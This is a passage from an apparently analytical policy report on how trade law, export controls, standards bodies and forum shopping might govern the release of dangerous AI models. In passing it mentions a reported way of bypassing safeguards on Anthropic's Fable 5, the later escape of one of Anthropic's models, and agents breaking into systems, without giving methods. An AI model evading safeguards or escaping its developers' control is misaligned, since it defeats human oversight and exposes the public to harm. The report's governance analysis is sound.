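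Since December 2019, a losing government has also been able to block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has too few members to hear appeals because the United States blocked appointments to it. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead. China could therefore get a final ruling on a European ban on its models, but probably not on an American one.

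The WTO's work on AI has mostly dealt with economics. Its *World Trade Report 2025* estimated that AI could raise the value of world trade by nearly 40% by 2040. Members can also use a WTO committee to question each other's draft technical rules, including those on AI. When trade ministers met in Cameroon in March 2026, a major digital issue was whether to keep their ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Such duties could affect the price of a foreign model but not whether a company may release it. If one member challenged another's ban on a model, a WTO panel would have to apply rules from the 1990s, as an earlier panel did when it judged Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops.

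GATS mainly covers foreign suppliers' access to a country's market, so it does little to stop a government from barring its own developers from serving foreigners. GATT does restrict export bans on goods, and China cited it in a December 2022 complaint about American chip controls. But GATT has a security exception too, and governments usually justify export controls on security grounds.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group

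Governments coordinate many of these controls through informal groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. Its lists cover conventional arms, advanced chips, sensors and some software. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers chemicals, pathogens and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. China belongs to neither group.

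Neither group is based on a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, and the lists bind companies only through the national laws or EU regulations that adopt them. Neither group can inspect a developer or overrule a member that approves a sale.

Wassenaar decisions require consensus, so Russia can also block a new entry on AI models. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several members have bypassed the deadlock by adopting similar national controls on items such as quantum computers. They could do the same for models, but those controls would not cover Chinese developers exporting from China.

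The Australia Group's lists include some software for DNA synthesisers, if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A biological design model that runs on an ordinary computer and only produces a sequence doesn't fit that entry. The group's guidelines also contain a "catch-all" rule, under which governments control unlisted items if they have told the exporter that a shipment may be for a chemical or biological weapon. This rule could stop a developer from installing a model for a suspicious customer, but it would do little about a public download, because the developer has no particular customer to refuse.

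### Technology that is already public

Both groups exclude technology in the public domain from their controls. Wassenaar defines this as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. The exclusion protects scientists who publish their work and spares officials from trying to control something anyone can already get.

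Weights that anyone may download and pass on fit this definition well. A developer that made every user promise not to share the weights would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

The US export regulation in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified software as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on a public website. Published software is not subject to the export regulations.

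Governments may disagree about whether the first upload of a model's weights needs an export licence, since the weights are private until then. Under the American wording, posting counts as publishing, which favours the developer. The Dutch government took a stricter view when it required scientists to get an export licence before publishing a paper on bird flu.

### How a control on spyware hit security researchers

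Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking tools shows what could go wrong with a list of dangerous models. In December 2013, members added controls related to "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, which also steals or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

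Security researchers use the same technology. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes code that exploits it to prove the flaw is real, then sends the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the new controls, sending those details could require an export licence, and the wait would leave users exposed.

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many from alarmed security experts. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of legal complications. In December 2017, four years after adopting the rule, Wassenaar's members corrected it by exempting technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The American version did not take effect until 2022.

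A control on AI models that are good at hacking would have the same difficulty, because defenders use them too. Exempting defensive work is practical when one researcher sends a file to one company, but much less so when a developer publishes weights, because the developer cannot know what each user will do with them. The existing controls also fit general-purpose models poorly, because such models are not "specially designed" for intrusion.

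Biological export controls can cause similar problems. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the danger. For example, a safety researcher might need a licence to show a foreign colleague a model's detailed answers about a listed pathogen, even if the two were testing a safeguard.

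### American controls on models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, because officials feared that thieves or intermediaries would pass them on to hostile governments.

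The control began at 10^26 training operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This threshold is ten times the EU AI Act's. By the same estimate of training compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

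The AI diffusion rule did not control weights that were freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, so publishing the weights of one very powerful model could have exempted several closed models.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it later, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The 2026 rule also deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS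 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule controls chips instead of models. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model, but a developer that has already trained one can publish it without an American licence.

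### The letter to Anthropic

The June 2026 order to Anthropic came between the two announcements about the weights rule and covered two named models instead of a category. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

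The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models would be diverted to such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the order covered foreigners everywhere, whatever they used the models for. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

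The department's weakest claim was that using a model through an API counts as an export. It had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

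Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary software. Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that computers run does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department could argue that a model is different because rivals can distil it, but distillation, like reconstructing source code, is a laborious way to extract something the user never receives. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but not obtain the software.

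On June 18, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation and public-notice procedures for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order therefore worked as a temporary safety measure despite its doubtful legal basis.

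### China's draft list

China's draft of October 16, 2026 is more systematic. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

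These categories mostly protect Chinese secrets. A model trained on public biology papers could be very dangerous without falling into either one. AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but that it also expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and they offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. These provisions suggest that a developer would need a licence to publish restricted technology for the first time, but that people could share it freely afterwards. If the final text keeps this distinction, Chinese officials could block the open-weight release of a model containing listed technology. Companies already have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies,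 Separates Service Access* (2026).

| Measure | What it controls | Use through an API | Free download | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Not controlled | Exempt | Never enforced, formally rescinded |
| US letter, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Controlled, on disputed grounds | Not at issue | Lifted |
| US rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips | Not controlled | Not controlled | In force |
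| Chinese draft, October 2026 | 23 AI technologies | Not controlled | Exempt once public, with simplified licensing for open-source exports | Draft, with some advance registration |

### Can an export rule stop a free download?

None of the American measures controls a model that is free to download, and China's draft seems to control one only before its first release. But governments can change this, because they made the public-domain exclusion themselves. The American regulation already has two exceptions to it. It still controls some encryption software after publication, as well as files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms, even if the files are free on the internet. The Commerce Department could add a third exception for the weights of models that exceed a danger threshold in tests.

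American developers would probably challenge such a rule as a restriction on free speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled against the government's licensing rules for publishing encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because people can't read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers their status unclear but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

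A licence requirement would have to apply before a model is uploaded to do much good. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after the upload, but only at the right "chokepoints". The chips needed to run the largest models are an obvious chokepoint, but controlling them would not stop someone from running a smaller model on a good home computer.

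Each government's rule would also apply mainly to its own developers. Even if the United States and China both required a license to publish dangerous model weights, a company in a country without such a rule could still post a model it had trained itself.

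## Standards organisations and how their standards become binding

A company can follow a technical standard even if its government has no law on AI. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules or methods, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the steps for testing software. Following one is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it, and by then a committee has settled the wording.

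### Who votes

Most of the formal international standards work on AI takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, lists 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42. The other main bodies are the ITU's standards sector (ITU-T), the engineers' association IEEE, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC, which work on AI together.

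| Body | Members | Who approves a standard |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | National members, with one vote each |
| ITU-T | Governments, plus companies and universities | Members, usually without a ballot if nobody raises a serious objection; governments decide on texts that affect regulation |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Those who join the ballot on that standard |
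| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies of 34 European countries | National members, with population also counting in formal votes |

ISO generally publishes a standard if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Neither the United States nor China has a veto at ISO, although both have one in the Security Council.

None of these bodies can forbid a release. The ITU is the only one founded by treaty, and its recommendations do not bind even the governments that approve them. The others are private associations. Independent auditors, not ISO, certify companies, and their strongest sanction against a developer is to withdraw its certificate.

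### The standards closest to the hazards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard for managing an organisation's AI work. The organisation has to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct its mistakes, and an auditor can certify that it does so. The standard sets no level of danger above which an organisation must keep a model private. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the standard treats risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which centres on the organisation's own goals. The organisation must also assess how its AI could affect people and society, but the organisation itself decides which results are acceptable.

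Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under this standard. Auditors check a company's procedures, not what its models can do, so the certification could not have ruled out the later escape of one of its models.

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (F.748.44, 2025) sets out ways to test models' understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. None of its chapters covers weapons, hacking or loss of control, and it sets no danger threshold. A model with excellent scores for knowledge and reasoning might be more useful to someone making a pathogen than one with poor scores. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading an effort to turn the recommendation into a testing system, Stokel-Walker reports.

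The ITU has two more related recommendations. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) describes F.748.77 as a general framework for assessing models' performance, reliability and security. F.748.46, which the AI Standards Hub lists, covers agents. Judging by their titles and summaries, both provide evaluation methods but set no limit on dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the ITU also launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Its work might help a victim find out whose agent had broken into their systems, but it would not contain the agent.

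Newer projects come closer to the hazards:

- **ISO/IEC 42119-8** would standardise benchmarking and red teaming (adversarial testing) for generative AI. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered it in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). It concerns test methods.
- **A preliminary ISO/IEC item on the safety of AI models** has the same person in charge, James Gealy of the organisation SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. "Preliminary" means that members have not yet approved it as a full project.
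- **INCITS 594202x**, an American project, deals directly with advanced cyber and biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as a framework for managing risk, so it too is mainly about process, though its drafters could still add a threshold.

### Why no standard says how dangerous is too dangerous

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. For example, an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This argument is weaker for the worst hazards, because help with making a pathogen is just as dangerous whether the developer built the model for banks or hospitals.

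Measurement is harder, because a threshold needs a test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results and that predicts real harm. Models have outscored expert virologists on written questions, but the randomised laboratory trial did not clearly show that models helped novices, so a committee would struggle to decide which score was too high. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require staged release with monitoring where thresholds are unknown. This would work for models offered as a service but not for published weights.

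Some developers have written their own limits. OpenAI's governance framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This definition doesn't specify which test result would show that a model could cause such an incident. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* notes that developers' practices are also hard to compare because they sort risks into different tiers.

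### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard becomes binding most directly when a legislature names it in a statute. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the "shall" clauses would become legal duties. If the statute names a particular edition, those duties stay the same until the legislature changes them, but otherwise the standards committee may be able to change the law by publishing a new edition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not make them follow any particular one.

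The EU uses "harmonised" standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but must then defend its own method. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a cited standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it.

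The harmonised standards now being prepared mainly cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter goes further than the published ISO and ITU standards. Signatories commit to release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code sets no common danger threshold, so each signatory must write and justify its own criteria, including tiers based on what a model can do. The Commission could challenge a signatory that ignored its criteria or made them extremely lenient.

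Contracts can also make a standard binding. A ministry can require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from anyone bidding to supply it with AI, and an insurer can make the certificate a condition of cover. A developer that breaks such a term could lose the customer or have a claim refused. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be weaker in AI than in industries where a few large buyers can dictate terms, because AI developers sell to so many sectors. Their interviewees also worried that certificates for models would soon be out of date. A developer that gives its weights away may have no customers to demand a certificate.

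### Article 2.4 and international trade

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate a product to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless those standards would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. The agreement would apply to downloaded weights only if they count as goods.

The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if the label gave more detail. Peru, which exported one of those species, had to prove that the international standard would protect consumers well enough, and did.

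Suppose a government required developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens before they put it on the market. A state challenging the rule could argue that the government should have used ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but it would probably lose because that standard contains no such test. The argument would be stronger if ISO adopted a standard for testing dangerous capabilities. Governments would then have to use it as a basis for their own rules, and a lenient standard could make strict national rules easier to challenge. Article 2.4 would not oblige any government to regulate models.

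### From committee draft to legal duty

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the Act, includes a clause on this procedure. The early dates below come from *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) and the standard's catalogue entry, and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert.

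| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC accept the Commission's request | May 2023 | |
| Committee draft ready for national comments | October 2025 | 29 months |
| Approval vote closes | June 11, 2026 | About 8 months |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 12, 2026 | 1 month |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 14, 2026 | 3 months |
| First high-risk duties apply | December 2, 2027 | Nearly 14 months |

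The whole process takes about 55 months, 26 of them after the committee draft. The last date comes from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act imposes the duty, and the standard gives companies a recognised way to meet it.

AI developers move much faster than standards bodies. Anthropic took about 13 months to go from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June 2026. At that pace, EN 18286 took about three model generations to get from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi, or roughly one and a half to three generations. The ITU can be quicker, since F.748.44 took nine months from registration to approval.

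In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their AI work by asking a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowing standards to skip the final vote after a positive round of comments (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which addresses the hazards more directly than EN 18286, was still a draft in May 2026.

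These delays also affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, cites late standards as one reason complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties, so a committee with no power over companies helped to delay the date on which they had to comply.

### Should governments rely on standards?

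Standards bodies bring together engineers who understand the technology, and their members include rival states. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that national delegations in ISO and the IEC have equal votes. American and Chinese experts can agree on how to run a test while their governments disagree about who should regulate the results. The brief also suggests that a small group of like-minded countries would be better placed to agree on safety thresholds, and that the United States and China could start with plans for responding to incidents.

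Critics say standards come too late. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, calls formal standards ideal but too slow for the technology. Roberts and Ziosi reply that bodies like ISO should stick to established practices, which they call the "trailing edge", and let faster organisations develop new tests. This division makes sense for incident reporting or computer security, where good practice changes less from one model to the next, but it doesn't help much with a new model whose dangerous abilities nobody yet knows how to measure.

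The internet is a limited precedent for setting AI standards faster. Its open, quickly revised protocols outpaced a more formal rival, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), but internet companies needed common protocols for their networks to connect, as Roberts and Ziosi point out. A model works without a safety standard, so developers have less reason to agree on one unless someone puts pressure on them.

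*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can punish brokers largely because American law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law, an AI developer could stay out of the new authority. The authority's rules probably would not count as international standards under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that the body writing such a standard must be open to all WTO members.

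Company influence is a problem in the older bodies too. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Large companies can also place experts on several national committees, which weakens the protection that one vote per country provides. However, the consumer group ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Excluding companies would also deprive committees of people who know how the models work. Company participation is most worrying when a committee sets a danger threshold, because companies would be deciding which of their own products they could sell.

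The objection that standards bodies can't enforce their standards is easier to answer, since most product standards depend on regulators, customers or courts for enforcement. But at least one of these must have some power over the developer. A company that publishes weights for free from a country with no AI law, and wants neither European customers nor insurance, can ignore every standard described here.

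## How states chose the favourable forum in cyber policy and biotechnology

Governments can often choose which international body handles an issue. Two bodies that cover the same subject may have different members, voting rules and aims, so a government that picks the more favourable one has an advantage before negotiations start. Governments have done this many times in disputes over the internet, cybercrime and biotechnology, and they have begun to do it with AI.

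### Ways to change the forum

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body whose rules or members are most likely to produce the result one wants. In trade, for example, a country with a complaint against a neighbour can sometimes choose between the WTO and a regional agreement. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that the country considers future disputes as well as its chance of winning this one. A WTO precedent can help it in later disputes with any other member, but those members can also use the precedent against it. A regional ruling affects fewer countries, and a government that wants no precedent may choose not to file a complaint.

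In one of Busch's examples, the United States took its complaint about Canada's protection of Canadian magazines to the WTO, although both countries belonged to the North American Free Trade Agreement. In another, Mexico used the North American agreement to complain about American tariffs on brooms. A government challenging a ban on one of its AI models would also have to choose its forum carefully, because a victory could make it harder to ban a foreign model later.

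*Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) examines a more ambitious strategy called regime shifting, in which a group of states moves an issue to another body to change the rules, not just to win one case. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries wanted weaker rules and could block changes at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how rich countries took the subject to the trade talks that created the WTO. Developing countries expected a limited deal on counterfeit goods, but in 1994 they had to accept minimum standards for intellectual property in general or lose the tariff cuts in the same package. They have since used the strategy themselves, raising their complaints about those standards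 in bodies for health, biodiversity and human rights.

States that cannot find a suitable body may create a rival, a strategy Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. Donor governments and private foundations did this in global health when they set up separate funds for vaccines and for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, although WHO already covered those areas. The threat of a rival can be enough to change the existing body, but only if other members believe the threat and nobody with a veto objects.

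States can choose a favourable forum more easily in a regime complex, where no body ranks above the others. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, by Raustiala and Victor, studied the rules on seeds and plant genes, which governments had negotiated in five separate settings. It found that a government could take different positions in different places because it sent different ministries. Environment officials discussed sharing the profits from plant genes at the biodiversity convention, while trade officials from the same governments defended patents at the WTO. Some states also wrote rules that deliberately clashed with another treaty, hoping to force a renegotiation, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency".

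### The Dubai telecommunications conference

In the early 2000s many governments disliked how engineers, companies and non-profit groups ran the internet's technical systems, partly because they thought it gave the United States too much control. China proposed an international internet organisation and a treaty in 2003, with support from developing countries. According to *Internet Governance and International Law* (Fidler, 2013), the UN summit on the subject instead produced the Internet Governance Forum in 2005, where governments and others can talk but not make decisions.

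Governments that wanted more control got a second chance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where every state has one vote. In 2006 the ITU decided to review its telecommunication regulations, a binding treaty from 1988 that made little provision for the internet. The review gave these governments a conference with the power to amend the treaty.

The conference met in Dubai in December 2012 and received 1,275 proposals. Russia wanted to give states equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had said the conference would not deal with internet governance and would decide by consensus. But after more than a week of stalemate, Iran's delegate called for a vote on a clause recognising states' "right of access" to international telecommunication services, according to EDRi's *WCIT*. African states had proposed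 the clause, which passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The Internet Governance Project thought the vote might explain why the talks collapsed.

Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed the new regulations, including China, Russia, Brazil and many African countries. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and the EU's members. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, Touré emphasised that the signatories represented most of the world's people.

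The supporters of government control won a vague duty to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and a non-binding resolution that gave all governments an equal role in internet governance. The new text binds only the states that accept it, so they gained no control over the countries where most of the large internet companies were based. The other states kept the 1988 version, and the world now has two sets of regulations. Fidler points out that governments never needed the treaty to control the internet at home. The dispute mostly used up time and goodwill, and it is hard to identify any network that became safer as a result.

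### Two UN groups on one subject

The next dispute was over how governments should behave online. Since 2004, the UN had dealt with this through small groups of government experts. According to SIPRI, three of the first five groups agreed on a report, but the fifth failed to do so in 2017.

In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to all 193 UN members, and the United States proposed another expert group. Each chose the format that suited it. The American resolution stayed closer to language that governments had already agreed, while a larger group gave Russia more potential allies and a chance to reopen the existing norms. Russia had helped to block the last expert group's report, but its delegate did not mention this when he argued against the format. Grigsby describes in *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms* how the delegate called the expert group an "exclusive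 club" and cited its recent failure as proof that the model no longer worked.

The General Assembly approved both groups. According to UNODA's *First Committee resolutions and decisions database*, Russia's resolution passed on December 5 by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American one passed on December 22 by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. The two resolutions received 257 votes in favour from 193 members, so at least 64 states supported both. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines said they would have preferred a single resolution but thought a small group of experts and a large group of generalists could complement each other.

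Grigsby was less hopeful, warning that only countries with large UN missions could follow two groups and that having two would encourage forum shopping. He was right about the burden, and ICT4Peace's *Cyber Security at the UN General Assembly First Committee* describes another clash between rival resolutions at a later session. But the groups contradicted each other less than he feared. Both reached consensus in 2021, and that autumn the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports. The UN did not renew the expert group. A second open working group ran until July 2025, when its members agreed to create the permanent Global Mechanism.

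Russia gained a lasting forum open to every state, and the United States kept the 2015 norms and the rule of consensus. Reaching this outcome took nearly seven years of argument, much of it about the format, during which governments added no binding rule on hacking. Merging the two groups was fairly simple because both belonged to the General Assembly and neither had a treaty that states would have had to renounce.

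### A rival to the Budapest Convention

Russia was also dissatisfied with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected particularly to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone legally entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. Russia had no realistic prospect of removing the clause, because it had never joined the convention and most parties supported it. In October 2017 it circulated a draft of a new treaty at the UN.

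The General Assembly suited this campaign because Russia could start negotiations by winning a majority vote. In November 2018 a committee of the Assembly passed a preliminary Russian resolution by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) found that every country it had classed as favouring a global and open internet voted against. In December 2019 the full Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting a treaty, although the supporters were fewer than half of the UN's members.

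The United States and its allies chose to negotiate, although many of them had refused to sign in Dubai. Much of the final text resembles the Budapest Convention, and the article on hacking tools is nearly identical. Near the end of the talks, Iran tried to remove some of the human-rights protections and lost by a wide margin. The Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024.

Russia got a UN treaty, but not the one it had drafted. Other countries may also gain, because China and others that would probably never join the Budapest Convention can now cooperate under common rules. Human-rights groups are seriously concerned that the treaty lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, since in some countries that includes criticising the government. More than seven years passed between Russia's draft and the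 Assembly's vote, and the treaty had still not taken effect when AI-assisted attacks increased in autumn 2026.

### One set of flu experiments and several answers

Biotechnology is a closer comparison to publishing a model's weights, because it has already had a dispute about whether to publish dangerous information. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

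The American government had helped fund the work and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to censor anyone, but the journals agreed to wait. The following month the researchers paused their experiments, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year.

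WHO called its own meeting in Geneva in February 2012. Many of the 22 participants were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, because health officials needed to know which mutations to look for and nobody had a workable system for sharing the withheld details only with people who needed them. At the end of March the American board considered revised versions and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

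The Dutch government still maintained that sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal was an export of controlled technology under EU law. Fouchier argued that basic research was exempt but applied under protest for a licence, which the government granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Like the later control on intrusion software, the export rule applied to people whose work was partly defensive.

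The choice of participants mattered here, even though each body became involved for its own reasons and nobody was forum shopping in the strict sense. A biosecurity board wanted to withhold the details, while a WHO meeting made up mostly of flu experts wanted to release them. Publication gave researchers the complete papers and let health officials look for the mutations, but it also made the methods permanently available to anyone with the necessary skills. The Dutch government had legal power over the papers, which the board and WHO lacked, and used it only after both advisory bodies had reached their conclusions.

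### Indonesia's virus samples

WHO's laboratories depend on countries to send them flu samples, which scientists use to track the virus and companies use to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, was angry that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without permission. Indonesia would provide the virus for free and might then be unable to afford the vaccine.

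Indonesia based its argument on a treaty outside the WHO system, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention recognises each state's authority over its own genetic resources, and Indonesia said that these included viruses. The claim was open to dispute because negotiators had been thinking mainly of plants and animals, but it let Indonesia present its refusal as a legal right. WHO could not force it to send samples.

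In May 2011, after four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that receive samples of potentially pandemic flu sign contracts with WHO and choose what to give in return, such as a tenth of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network also pay half of its running costs. The contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the framework is not a treaty. WHO got a form of legal power over companies without amending its Constitution, because its laboratories held samples the companies needed.

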